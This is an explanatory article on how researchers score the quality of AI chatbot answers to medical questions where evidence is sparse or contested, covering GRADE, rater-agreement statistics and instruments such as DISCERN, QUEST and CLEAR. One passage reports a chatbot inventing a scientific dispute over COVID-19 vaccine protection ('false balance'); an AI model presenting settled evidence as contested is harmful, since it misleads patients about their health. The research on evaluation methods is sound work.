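# Measuring the quality of AI health answers where medical evidence is sparse or contested

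## What makes a medical question sparse or contested, and why is an answer to it hard to score?

Researchers try to measure how accurate and complete a chatbot's reply to a medical question is, and how candid it is about how much doctors know. They have raters, usually physicians and sometimes other language models, score replies against a checklist, a list of criteria or a published guideline. Chatbots are now a common source of health information. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 22% to get information about treatments.

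Some medical questions have a settled answer, such as whether compression stockings prevent blood clots on long flights. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews (structured searches for, and summaries of, all the studies on a question), uses this as a worked example in its handbook for reviewers. Across nine studies, the stockings cut the risk of a symptomless clot in a deep vein by about 90% (risk ratio 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.26). For a traveller at low risk, that means a fall from about 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A one-line answer key would be enough to score replies to this question. A reply that says stockings make no difference is wrong, and one that says they halve the risk is right about the direction of the effect but wrong about its size.

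Suppose instead that the parent of a child with spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, asks whether exercise would help. *Guidelines or Other Guidance Documents for Rare Diseases in the Netherlands* (Hieltjes, Gaasterland and colleagues, 2026) describes considerable uncertainty about whether physical training helps or harms people with types II and III of the disease, even though new drugs have improved the outlook. An examiner therefore has no correct answer to score against. Advice to train gently and advice to hold back may both be defensible, and a rater who marks one of them down is applying a personal preference. The rater can correct only claims about the evidence itself. For example, a reply that says research has settled the question is wrong, whether training turns out to help or harm.

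### Four situations

A medical question is sparse when few or no good studies address it, as with exercise in spinal muscular atrophy and many other questions about rare diseases. European rules count a disease as rare when it affects no more than 1 person in 2,000. Barth syndrome, an inherited metabolic disorder, affects fewer than 1 in 100,000 newborns, and a single expert centre handles most of the Dutch patients. Trials struggle to recruit from such small and scattered groups. Yet *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation of guidelines in rare diseases* puts the total number of people affected by rare diseases worldwide at 263 to 446 million, spread over 6,000 to 7,000 diseases. Online, a sparse question may also fall into a data void, where so little reliable content exists that whatever somebody has published fills the search results.

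Some medical questions are contested because the existing studies point different ways. Another of Cochrane's worked examples concerns probiotics for children on antibiotics. Five studies with 897 children measured how long diarrhoea lasted. It lasted about four days without probiotics and was 0.6 days shorter on average with them, but the results varied far more from study to study than chance would explain, and the reviewers could not say why. The confidence interval for the reduction ran from 0.02 days (about half an hour) to 1.18 days. A chatbot that cites only the most favourable of the five studies would mislead a parent even if it quoted that study accurately.

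A medical question is contested when informed parties, such as researchers, clinicians, guideline bodies and patients, reach opposing conclusions. One long-running dispute is over whether people whose symptoms linger after treatment for Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, should take more antibiotics. The Infectious Diseases Society of America recommends against it when there is no evidence of continuing infection. The International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society supports further treatment for some of these patients, and many patients agree with it. The two societies know the same trials but disagree about what they prove, and about how much weight to give a clinician's experience or a patient's report alongside them.

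The word "informed" in that definition matters for scoring because a chatbot can also invent a dispute. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute for Biomedical Innovation put questions on cancer, vaccines and other topics prone to misinformation to versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, he found "elements of false balance" in what Grok wrote on COVID-19 vaccines, as if researchers still disputed that the vaccines protect against severe illness. A reply that sets out both sides should therefore gain credit on lingering Lyme symptoms but lose it on vaccines. The rater has to decide whether a question is contested before scoring the reply, and raters can disagree about that.

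A literature is captured when the research or web pages on a question come largely from parties with a stake in the conclusion. Roche developed the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) with a partner company and sponsored the trials on which the drug's reputation rested. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, cite the drug as a case where later scrutiny cast doubt on accepted benefits. The doubts came from a systematic review of clinical study reports, the long trial documents that companies prepare for regulators, which contain much that journal articles leave out. Findings from parties with a stake can still be true, but a rater can easily mistake a captured literature for a settled one, because both can consist of several studies that agree, with nobody objecting.

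These situations can overlap. A new drug for a rare disease may have two small trials, both run by the company that sells it, and the few specialists able to judge the trials may have taken part in them. Thin evidence also leaves more room for dispute, because people have to rely more on judgment. The situations can also occur together within one question. For children under five, the probiotics table shows a fairly firm result: the share who get diarrhoea falls from 22.3% to 8.9%. For older children, the estimate is compatible with a sizeable benefit and with some harm. Only 11 of 16 trials reported any data on side effects, and the reviewers suspected selective reporting. A parent who asks "should I give my child probiotics with the antibiotics?" is asking about all of this, and a single mark for the reply combines parts that could be scored against an answer key with parts that could not.

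### Reference standards and the certainty of evidence

Raters decide whether an answer is right or wrong by comparing it with a reference standard, which may be a guideline, a review or the judgment of experts. The standard's trustworthiness depends on the studies it is based on. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely adopted way to express that trustworthiness, and more than 100 organisations endorse it.

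BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* sets out the procedure. Reviewers first fix the question: which patients, which alternatives, which outcomes. They then rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately, on four levels:

| Certainty | How the true effect relates to the estimate |
|---|---|
| High | Reviewers are confident that the two are similar |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close |
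| Low | The true effect might be markedly different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five faults: flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies, estimates too imprecise to guide a decision, results that disagree, patients or outcomes that differ from the ones in question, and signs that unfavourable studies were not published. Less often, they raise the rating, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose. The overall rating for a question is usually the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision.

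Three of the four situations can affect a GRADE rating. Having few studies makes the evidence imprecise, conflicting studies make it inconsistent, and a captured literature raises the suspicion of publication bias, which BMJ Best Practice describes as more common where industry funds most of the published work. GRADE has no category for disputes among experts because it rates bodies of evidence, not the people who read them. It does not remove such disputes either, since two assessors may reasonably assign different levels to the same studies.

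High-certainty evidence is uncommon, so raters often lack a firm answer key, and not only for rare diseases. Howick and colleagues drew a random sample of 2,428 Cochrane reviews published between 2008 and 2021 and found 1,567 eligible treatments and other interventions, each compared with placebo, no treatment or usual care. For 10.1% of these interventions, the evidence on the first main outcome was of high certainty. Only 5.6% also showed a statistically significant benefit and were described as effective by the review's authors. For 58%, no outcome had evidence above low certainty. Many of the other treatments may well work, but without high-quality evidence to show it. The shares also don't describe medical care in general, because review authors choose their topics and the sample left out comparisons between two active treatments. *Patient-important outcomes in systematic reviews* (2018)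 reports similar figures for 1,414 outcomes in 290 Cochrane reviews. The evidence was of high certainty for 12% of outcomes and of low or very low certainty for 45%, and no trial had measured or reported a further 12%.

For rare diseases, however, there is often no guideline to score an answer against. Hieltjes and colleagues report that a national fund in the Netherlands chooses which specialist guidelines to pay for using criteria that include relevance across specialties and prevalence, and that the prevalence criterion excludes virtually all rare diseases. *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Rare Diseases* (2017) adds that randomised trials are scarce and that funders prefer to invest in common conditions. Panels that write a guideline anyway must draw on other kinds of evidence. *Strategies for eliciting and synthesizing evidence for guidelines in rare diseases* (2019) describes guideline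 work on haemophilia, sickle cell disease and a rare clotting disorder that used patient registries, qualitative research, systematic observation forms and indirect evidence. This is a sensible response to the shortage, but it gives a rater a weaker basis for scoring an answer. The quality of the resulting guidelines is also hard to check. *A systematic scoping review on quality criteria for clinical practice guidelines* (2026) found no set of criteria made for rare diseases.

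Spinal muscular atrophy has a Dutch guideline, written for physiotherapists who were supervising training near patients' homes, far from the one expert centre, and needed guidance. A researcher could now score chatbot replies against it. The score would be useful, but it would only show how closely a reply matches the panel's recommendations, which the panel wrote because the evidence had left the matter uncertain. GRADE distinguishes strong recommendations, which nearly all informed people would follow, from weak ones, where informed people will choose differently. A reply that departs from a weak recommendation and gives reasons is therefore hard to call an error. Recommendations are more likely to be weak when the certainty of the evidence is low.

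Systematic reviews have a different limitation. When the evidence is sparse or conflicting, a good review describes it, for example with "may decrease the duration of diarrhoea", but doesn't say what to do. A rater can use that description to check a reply's confidence, but not its advice. When neither guidelines nor reviews settle the question, raters are left with expert consensus, which therefore carries the most weight where experts have the least evidence.

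### Reliability and validity

Many studies have raters score replies without any firm standard. How useful those scores are depends on their inter-rater reliability and validity. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters give the same reply the same score. Validity is whether the score measures what people take it to measure, here the quality or correctness of the reply.

Simple percentage agreement flatters raters, because two people who call nearly everything good will agree often without reading closely. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters sort 100 replies into good and poor:

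| | Rater B: good | Rater B: poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: poor | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 replies, so raw agreement is 85%. Rater A calls 88% of the replies good and Rater B 87%. If each handed out those verdicts at random, both would say "good" for 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of replies and both would say "poor" for 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, a chance agreement of about 78%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

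kappa = (0.850 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figure of 0.31 is low because, as the table shows, the raters agreed on only five of the 20 replies that at least one of them called poor. If the purpose is to catch bad answers, 0.31 is a better measure of the raters' agreement than 85%.

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and poor replies. If the raters had the same 15 disagreements but agreed on 43 good replies and 42 poor ones, raw agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.70. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the share of good replies was similar in both.

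For scores on a numerical scale, such as 1 to 5 or a total out of 80, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality between replies, rather than from differences in raters' severity, inconsistent scoring or other error. An ICC of 0.30 means that only 30% of the variation comes from the replies. If all the replies are about equally good, the ICC can be low even when raters never differ by more than a point. Some versions of the ICC also ignore a constant gap between raters, so a rater who always scores two points lower than a colleague does not lower it.

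Neither statistic measures whether the raters are right. Howick and colleagues recall that experts once recommended putting infants to sleep on their stomachs, thinking this made them less likely to choke on vomit, until large studies found that the position raised the risk of sudden infant death. Doctors also widely prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs to reduce deaths from heart attacks, and a placebo-controlled trial then found that the drugs increased them. Two paediatricians who shared the old view of infant sleep would both have marked a leaflet recommending it as correct, and their kappa over a set of leaflets on infant sleep could have been perfect.

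Agreement among raters is good evidence of correctness when they reach their views independently and from sound information. Raters who trained on the same textbooks, or who looked the question up in the same literature captured by vested interests, share mistakes as well as knowledge. Adding more of these raters increases confidence in the average score without correcting their shared errors. User opinion doesn't solve this problem either. In the Pew survey, 95% of those who use chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, but people who ask because they don't know the answer are poorly placed to notice a wrong one.

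Researchers usually check whether scores are valid by comparing them with a reference standard to see whether the high-scoring replies are correct. This is straightforward for compression stockings, but there is no reference standard for exercise in spinal muscular atrophy or antibiotics for lingering Lyme symptoms. A study of such questions can still report good agreement between raters (kappa), but this doesn't show whether the best-scoring replies were right.

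### Two families of scoring method

Researchers have scored health answers without an answer key in two broad ways. Some use a quality instrument, a fixed checklist or scale that applies to health information on any condition. DISCERN, designed for written information about treatment choices, is among the best known. Others write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for one question or type of question, as physicians did for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations.

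The methods fail in different places on the two opening questions. A rater using a quality instrument would judge replies about stockings and about exercise in spinal muscular atrophy in the same way. The rater might check whether a reply names its sources, describes risks as well as benefits and admits uncertainty, all without knowing whether the advice is sound. The instrument can therefore be used where no answer key exists, but a well-presented reply with the wrong facts about stockings may score well. A rubric for the stockings question can include points for the right direction and roughly the right size of effect. For the exercise question, the rubric's writers must first decide what a good reply would contain, so the criteria depend on their own judgement about something the evidence leaves uncertain.

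## What do the established instruments ask about a text?

Most of the instruments researchers use to assess the quality of chatbot replies are older than chatbots. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* (Cruvinel, Jorge and Lotto, 2026) lists DISCERN and the JAMA benchmarks among the most widely used tools for online health information, and notes that researchers increasingly use DISCERN on text from language models. Nobody has officially validated a version of DISCERN for that purpose. Many of the difficulties in scoring a chatbot with it arise because its developers designed it for leaflets, books, factsheets and newspaper articles.

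### The origins of DISCERN

A team from the University of Oxford and several health organisations developed DISCERN in the late 1990s, with funding from the British Library and the National Health Service. *The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) describes its purpose as helping people judge written consumer information about treatment choices. These include complementary therapies, self-care, waiting and having no treatment. DISCERN is meant to let a patient rate a leaflet alone, without specialist knowledge or looking anything up, which explains much of what it leaves out.

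The DISCERN team started from real patient material on three conditions with varying degrees of evidence: heart attack, endometriosis (in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it) and chronic fatigue syndrome. A panel of 15 people analysed a random sample of this material. The panel then used a first draft of the instrument to rate fresh material, and the team revised the draft after measuring and debating the disagreements. The panel included a clinician and a patient-group member for each condition. For chronic fatigue syndrome these were Michael Sharpe, from a university department of psychiatry, and Ian Barratt, from the patient organisation Action for ME. Patients and psychiatrists have disagreed for decades about what causes the illness and how to treat it, but people on opposite sides can still agree that a leaflet ought to name its sources and admit what doctors don't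 know. Criteria of that sort make up a good part of DISCERN.

In the last round, 15 providers of health information and 13 members of self-help groups rated leaflets from 19 national self-help organisations. *DISCERN* (1999), the journal article on the project, reports that these raters agreed with each other less than the panel members had, and that agreement varied by question.

### Questions and marks

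DISCERN has 15 questions and a final overall rating. Charnock says the first eight concern a publication's "reliability", meaning whether a reader can trust it as a source, which is different from inter-rater reliability.

| Section | Question | What the rater looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trustworthiness | 1 | A clear statement of aims |
| | 2 | Delivery of what the aims promised |
| | 3 | Fit with the reader's needs and circumstances |
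| | 4 | The sources behind the claims |
| | 5 | The dates of those sources |
| | 6 | Balance and freedom from bias |
| | 7 | Pointers to further help and reading |
| | 8 | Mention of uncertainty |
| 2. Treatment choices | 9 | How each treatment works |
| | 10 | Benefits of each treatment |
| | 11 | Risks of each treatment |
| | 12 | What happens without treatment |
| | 13 | Effects on quality of life |
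| | 14 | The existence of other options |
| | 15 | Help with making a decision together with others |
| 3. Overall | 16 | Quality as a whole |

Raters mark each question from 1 (a definite no) to 5 (a definite yes), using their own judgment to choose between 2, 3 and 4 for partial fulfilment. If a text states no aims, the rater gives question 1 the lowest mark and skips question 2. Question 16 is an "intuitive summary" of the other answers. A text deserves a high rating only if it scored 4 or 5 on most of them, and Charnock advises against using a text that scored 1 or 2 on most.

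Charnock doesn't tell raters to add up their answers, but researchers who study chatbots usually do, and then sort the totals into bands. *AI Chatbots as Sources of STD Information*, a study of replies about sexually transmitted diseases, found no official bands and took a set from earlier literature. These run from very poor (16 to 26 points) to excellent (63 to 75). The bottom of this scale is the minimum for all 16 questions, which give totals from 16 to 80, but the top is the maximum for the first 15 alone, which give totals from 15 to 75. A reply rated 4 on every question is therefore excellent if question 16 is counted (64 points) but only good if it isn't (60 points).

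### Six questions in detail

For question 4, the rater looks for references beside the main claims about treatment and for a list of sources at the end. A text with both can get 5, and a text with only one gets a partial mark. The rater doesn't judge the quality of the sources. In one of Charnock's fictitious examples, a leaflet gets 5. It cites a patients' association as saying that postponing treatment doesn't increase the risk of lung damage, and it gives the association's address and telephone number at the end. By the same rule, a reply that cites two trials from the company selling a drug can score as well as one that cites an independent review.

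Question 5 is about dates, mainly those of the sources. A leaflet that gives only its own date gets a partial mark. A text that scored 1 for sources cannot score high for dates, so leaving out references lowers both scores. Old evidence does not lower the score if the text shows how old the evidence is, so a leaflet with the old advice on infant sleep could have earned 5 on both questions by giving full, dated references.

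Raters judge balance (question 6) from their impression of the whole text. A range of sources and evidence of outside review count in its favour. Raters should be wary of a text that promotes one treatment, relies on single cases or uses alarming language. Charnock's example of a text that deserves a 1 praises a skin treatment on the word of the scientist who sells it and of one patient with a "miraculous" cure. Most people would distrust that text without an instrument. A text based on a literature captured by commercial interests seldom looks so suspicious, because several soberly summarised company trials also count as a range of sources.

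Charnock adds that raters should ignore what they know about the author or producer, because respected doctors and charities can write poor leaflets and unknown authors can write good ones. This is fair to small patient groups. It also means that a rater who knows a manufacturer wrote the text should judge bias only from the text itself.

Question 8, on uncertainty, is the most relevant to questions where evidence is sparse or contested. Charnock gives several reasons why the best treatment may be unclear: no evidence exists, the evidence is contradictory, or nobody knows who is likely to benefit or come to harm. The rater also looks for differences in expert opinion. This scope suits such questions very well, but full marks are easy to earn. One of the examples rated 5 mentions only that a minority of women will have side effects and that doctors can't always tell beforehand which women.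 A reply about antibiotics for lingering Lyme symptoms could therefore earn a 5 by saying that people respond differently, without mentioning that two medical societies give opposite advice. Charnock acknowledges that raters cannot use question 8 to tell whether a text covers all the uncertainty, because they would have to check other sources.

Raters can also miss the opposite error. A reply that invents a dispute about COVID-19 vaccines clearly refers to uncertainty, so a rater who judges only the text has no reason to mark it down on question 8 and may even find it balanced.

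Questions 10 and 11 require even less. A text scores 5 on question 10 if it mentions any benefit of each treatment it describes, and 5 on question 11 if it mentions any risk of each. Neither score depends on how large the effect is or who is likely to experience it. A reply that understates the effect of compression stockings therefore scores the same on question 10 as one that gives the right figure. One of Charnock's examples of a 5 promises that the treatment will completely cure most people within weeks.

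When a treatment is untested, these instructions can give an honest answer a low score. Suppose a reply on spinal muscular atrophy says that nobody has established whether exercise helps. Read literally, the instructions give it 1 on question 10 because it describes no benefit, while a reply that confidently promises stronger muscles gets 5. Question 9 has the same weakness, since a reply can easily describe a plausible mechanism for an untested treatment. Charnock presents her hints as a guide, not as fixed rules, and a sensible rater would probably not apply them so literally, but the score then depends on the rater.

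Text written by people often scores low on several of these questions. *Quality and reliability of clear aligner information on Brazilian orthodontists' websites* covers 113 sites. On average they scored 3.1 for benefits, 1.2 for dates, 1.2 for uncertainty, 1.1 for risks and 1.1 for sources, so a chatbot reply that scores 1 for sources does about as well as these sites.

### Limits that the developers stated

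Charnock states that raters cannot use DISCERN to assess a text's accuracy or the scientific quality of the evidence behind it, because this would require checking other sources. The University of Oxford's *DISCERN* page still carries this warning. Raters can look for common causes of inaccuracy, such as bias, undated information and claims that readers cannot check. This approach is reasonable for texts in general, since errors are more likely to go uncorrected when nobody can trace a claim, but a single reply can be an exception. Separate tests would have to establish whether higher scores go with greater accuracy.

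DISCERN also leaves out layout, graphics and readability. Other guidance already covered them, and Charnock points out that a readable text may still be uninformative or wrong. The case for this choice is stronger now than it was in 1998, because chatbots write fluently.

Another rule forbids using individual questions or groups of questions separately, though a rater may leave out one that doesn't fit, such as the question on having no treatment when the leaflet is about labour and birth. The University of Oxford's *Instructions* keep both the rule and the exception. The rule makes sense for a patient choosing between leaflets, but when the medical evidence is contested, the total can hide the item of most interest. A reply that ignores a dispute loses four marks on question 8 but can regain them by listing support groups, which raises question 7 from 1 to 5. Reporting question 8 alongside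 the total would show the loss without discarding the rest of the instrument.

### Shortened versions of DISCERN

Rating each reply on sixteen questions takes time, and researchers have produced shorter versions despite the rule. *Brief DISCERN, six questions for the evaluation of evidence-based content* (2009) describes one based on ratings of 388 mental health websites. Its six questions cover treatment information and reliability, and a total of 16 or more out of 30 indicates good content.

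Studies that use "Brief DISCERN" may not all ask the same questions. Vurture, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Commonly Asked Questions in Urogynecology*, put ten questions about pelvic floor disorders to ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 and had specialists rate the replies with Brief DISCERN. Their scoring table lists the first six questions of the full DISCERN instrument, which include none specifically about treatment and none about uncertainty. This seems inconsistent with the two groups of questions in the original Brief DISCERN, yet they kept its cut-off of 16.

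Nine of the ten replies reached 16, although ChatGPT gave no references. A reply with the lowest mark for both sources and dates can still score 22, because the other four questions are worth up to 20 points. The raters unanimously gave 22, the highest score in the study, to the reply about which foods are safe with painful bladder syndrome. A text can therefore be rated "good quality" on this scale even if it gives a patient no way to check anything.

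The five-item modified DISCERN is a different abridgement. As *Readability, reliability and quality of responses generated by ChatGPT, gemini, and perplexity* describes it, raters give one point each for clear aims, reliable sources, balance, additional sources of information and mention of uncertainty. It keeps uncertainty, the most important item for contested questions, but drops benefits and risks. Raters using the full instrument check whether the sources are clear, while those using the short one judge whether the sources are reliable, which takes knowledge of the field that they may lack for a rare disease. Because each item is scored 0 or 1, a passing "more research is needed" may earn the same point as a careful account of a dispute.

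### Other instruments for leaflets and websites

The JAMA benchmarks are shorter still. They come from *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet* (Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio, 1997), an editorial in the Journal of the American Medical Association. Raters give one point each for authorship, attribution of sources, currency (a date) and disclosure. Cruvinel and colleagues explain disclosure as covering ownership, sponsorship and conflicts of interest, so the benchmarks include a direct check for interested parties, which DISCERN lacks. But a manufacturer's page that names its author, references, date and owner still gets full marks, however the manufacturer's interest has affected the content.

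EQIP (Ensuring Quality Information for Patients) dates from 2004 and usually has 20 items. It shares much of its content with DISCERN, including treatment options, benefits and side effects. The main difference, noted in *Evaluating Written Patient Information for Eczema in German*, is that seven of EQIP's items concern language and design, so more than a third of the score can depend on how a text reads and looks. A longer version has 36 items, which *Written patient information materials used in general practices* divides into 18 on content, 12 on structure and six on identification, such as who paid for the material and which sources it used. Two studies that report an "EQIP score" out of 100 may therefore have used different versions.

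The Global Quality Score is a single mark from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very high). *Challenges of using generative artificial intelligence for diabetes patient education* describes it as a subjective assessment of how useful and reliable a response is overall. It is quick to assign, and a knowledgeable rater can lower it for a factual error. The mark doesn't show whether the rater did this, so a 4 might reflect sound advice, a pleasant structure or both.

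Websites have an instrument of their own in QUEST, the Quality Evaluation Scoring Tool, which Robillard, Jun and colleagues, in *The QUEST for quality online health information*, tested in 2018 on articles about Alzheimer's disease. It works for prevention and other topics as well as treatment, and each possible mark has its own description, which leaves raters less to interpret. The seven items carry different weights:

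| QUEST item | Most points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 9 | Identifiable scientific studies for most claims |
| Conflict of interest | 6 | No promotion of a product or service |
| Tone | 6 | Cautious wording, with limitations or contrasting findings |
| Authorship | 2 | The author's name and qualifications |
| Currency | 2 | A date within the last five years |
| Type of study | 2 | Trials, other clinical studies or meta-analyses |
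| Complementarity | 1 | Support for the patient's relationship with a doctor |

The weights suit disputed treatments better than DISCERN's equal marks do. Words such as "cure" and "guarantee" lower the tone score towards zero, and a text can lose six of its 28 points for overconfidence. The item on study type suits questions with sparse evidence less well. An article that relies on observational studies gets one point and an article on trials gets two, so an article on a rare disease loses a point if no trials exist. The conflict-of-interest item covers only promotion within the article, so a neutral summary of manufacturer-funded trials keeps all six points.

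### CLEAR, an instrument for AI output

Sallam, Barakat and Sallam (2023), in *Pilot Testing of a Tool to Standardize the Assessment of the Quality*, designed CLEAR specifically for text from AI models. Raters judge whether the content is sufficient, accurate, evidence-based, clear and free of irrelevant information. Each item gets 1 to 5 points, for a total of 5 to 25. Sallam et al. divide the totals into poor, average and very good, but call this division arbitrary.

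The accuracy item is an advance on the leaflet instruments, but raters have to work out the correct answer themselves. In the pilot, 32 health professionals rated eight short statements, including that smoking is harmless and that cinnamon cures high blood pressure. Two of the developers then rated replies from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard to five questions, such as whether kissing can transmit AIDS and, from a false premise, why the COVID-19 vaccine contains a tracking microchip. Mean total scores ranged from 20.6 for ChatGPT 3.5 to 24.4 for Bing.

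Health professionals know the answers to most of these questions. The one closest to being contested was whether vaping helps people stop smoking, and all four replies got full marks for accuracy on it. If the question had been about exercise in spinal muscular atrophy, scoring the same item would have required knowledge that nobody has. CLEAR has no item for uncertainty either, so a reply that correctly describes the evidence as thin gets no specific credit for that, and the rater might even mark it down as insufficient.

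This is how the instruments compare on the properties that matter most here:

| Instrument | Sources | Balance | Uncertainty | Accuracy | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | Named and dated | Yes | Any clear mention | No | No |
| "Brief DISCERN" as Vurture and colleagues used it | Named and dated | Yes | No | No | No |
| Modified DISCERN | Reliable, in the rater's view | Yes | Any mention | No | Clarity of aims only |
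| JAMA benchmarks | Named and dated | Disclosure of interests only | No | No | No |
| EQIP | Partly, depending on version | Benefits and risks | No dedicated item | No | Yes |
| Global Quality Score | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately |
| QUEST | Named, with type of study | Promotion and tone | Limitations, within tone | No | No |
| CLEAR | Whether evidence-based | No | No | Yes, from the rater's knowledge | Clarity |

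### Leaflet items and chatbot replies

A leaflet goes out to strangers, so its writers need to state who it is for and what it covers. In a chat, the user's question sets the aim. One DISCERN rater can give a reply 5 for aims because it clearly addresses the question, while another gives it 1 because it has no opening statement, and then skips question 2. If the first rater also gives 5 on question 2, their totals differ by nine points even though they agree about everything in the reply.

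Charnock excluded the author from question 4 because nearly every leaflet names one, so the information wouldn't separate good leaflets from bad. It doesn't separate good chatbot replies from bad either, because they almost never name an author. In *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (July 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues put 17 questions about primary aldosteronism, a hormonal cause of high blood pressure, to four chatbots. The median JAMA score was 0 out of 4 for ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5) and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 1 for Copilot and Perplexity. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher scores largely to the way Copilot and Perplexity search the web and show links. The benchmarks therefore mostly measured a product feature and did little to distinguish one reply from another.

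The date of an AI reply is the moment when the user asks, so it doesn't show how old the content is. A model can write a sentence today from text that was already out of date when the model was trained. The dates of the studies still matter, and DISCERN's question 5 already puts them first. Question 4, on sources, also applies fairly well to AI replies. Under the current hints in the University of Oxford's *The DISCERN Questionnaire*, links to online sources are an acceptable means of checking. Outside review, one of the signs of balance in question 6, can't apply to a reply that has only just been generated.

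Sometimes an instrument does not suit the user's question. Only two of the 17 questions about aldosteronism concerned treatment, but Chen and colleagues applied all of DISCERN to every reply. They gave a score of 1 to any treatment item that a reply did not address, reasoning that the instrument has no "not applicable" option, although Charnock does let raters exclude irrelevant items. An explanation of what aldosterone is could therefore lose marks for not describing the risks of treatment, even though the user had not asked about treatment.

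| Chatbot, July 2026 | Median DISCERN, all 17 questions | Median DISCERN, two treatment questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 33 | 49 |
| Copilot | 43 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 51 |
| Perplexity | 42 | 53 |

Copilot falls from first place to last. Chen and colleagues say that two questions are too few to rank anything, but the jump of up to 16 points shows how much the choice of questions had lowered the scores.

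Researchers have dealt with such items in other ways. *Artificial intelligence as a source of psychotherapy-related psychoeducation*, which applies EQIP to replies about a trauma therapy, codes unsuitable items as not applicable and leaves them out of the calculation. In *Quality, transparency, and readability of artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, on the rare bone disease fibrous dysplasia, raters could answer only yes or no, but for some items they could accept an "appropriate equivalent" for the type of question. The choice of method can change a reply's rating. If a reply fully meets 12 of EQIP's 20 items, partly meets four, and the other four don't apply, it scores 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, with half marks for "partly" and the unsuitable items left out. The same reply scores 60% if only a full yes counts and all 20 items stay in. On the bands Chen and colleagues use, the first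 score is excellent and the second is good.

The argument for adapting the instruments is that a reply should be marked only on what could have been improved, and a chatbot can't acquire a qualified author by writing more carefully. But every adaptation makes it harder to compare the results with those for leaflets or from earlier studies, and patients lose out when some of this information is missing. Someone who reads an unsigned text with no references has no one to hold responsible for it, whether a charity or a computer produced it. Dropping an item because every chatbot fails it would hide this lack of accountability.

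A workable compromise is to sort the instruments' items by purpose. Raters can drop the item on stated aims, because the user's question already sets the aim, and they need to record facts about the product, such as who runs it, only once per chatbot. The items on sources and their dates should stay as they are. The disclosure item is worth rewriting, because a reply doesn't have a sponsor as a leaflet does, but the studies it cites often do. A rater could check whether the reply includes who funded those studies. None of these instruments currently requires this.

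## How far do raters agree when they score AI answers?

DISCERN's developers tested how far people agree when they use it, and reported weighted kappas for question 16, the overall rating, in their 1999 article, *DISCERN*. Weighted kappa suits a five-point scale better than plain kappa because it counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5, while plain kappa counts both as full disagreements.

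| Raters | Weighted kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.59 |
| Providers of health information | 0.40 | 0.36 to 0.43 |
| Members of self-help groups | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.27 |

The panel had written the criteria and rated different material from the other groups, so its higher agreement is hard to interpret. The providers and the self-help members rated leaflets from the same organisations, so the gap between their agreement scores (0.40 and 0.23) is more informative. Raters agreed more when they had experience with the instrument and professional knowledge of health information for the public.

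DISCERN is meant for patients to use alone, but the people most like patients agreed least, so one patient's rating of a leaflet only weakly predicts another's. The developers concluded that patients would still benefit from using it but would do better with training. Studies of chatbots mostly avoid the problem by using clinicians as raters. Clinicians know the disease, but many have never used DISCERN before, and their scores don't show what a patient would conclude from the same reply.

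### Agreement on chatbot replies

Two doctors can disagree widely even about answers to simple questions. For *Assessing the Quality and Reliability of AI-Generated Responses to Common Hypertension Queries*, Vinufrancis, Al Hussein and colleagues (2024) put ten questions about high blood pressure, such as "What is hypertension", to ChatGPT and ChatSonic in October 2023. Two specialists in internal medicine rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had produced them. On the Global Quality Score, the first gave a 4 or 5 to two of ChatGPT's replies and all ten of ChatSonic's, while the second gave a 4 or 5 to nine of each. ChatSonic was therefore far better than ChatGPT by the first doctor's scores but only equal to it by the second's.

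Other studies report nearly perfect agreement. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* (Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues, 2025) asked chatbots for everything a patient needs to know before consenting to one of six cancer operations. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used questions about rectal prolapse, in which part of the bowel slips out of place. Both found ICCs of about 0.95. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Source of Patient-Oriented Information on Gingival Recession* (Karakış Akcan, Özlü Uçan and colleagues, 2026) used 288 questions about receding gums and found an ICC of 0.90.

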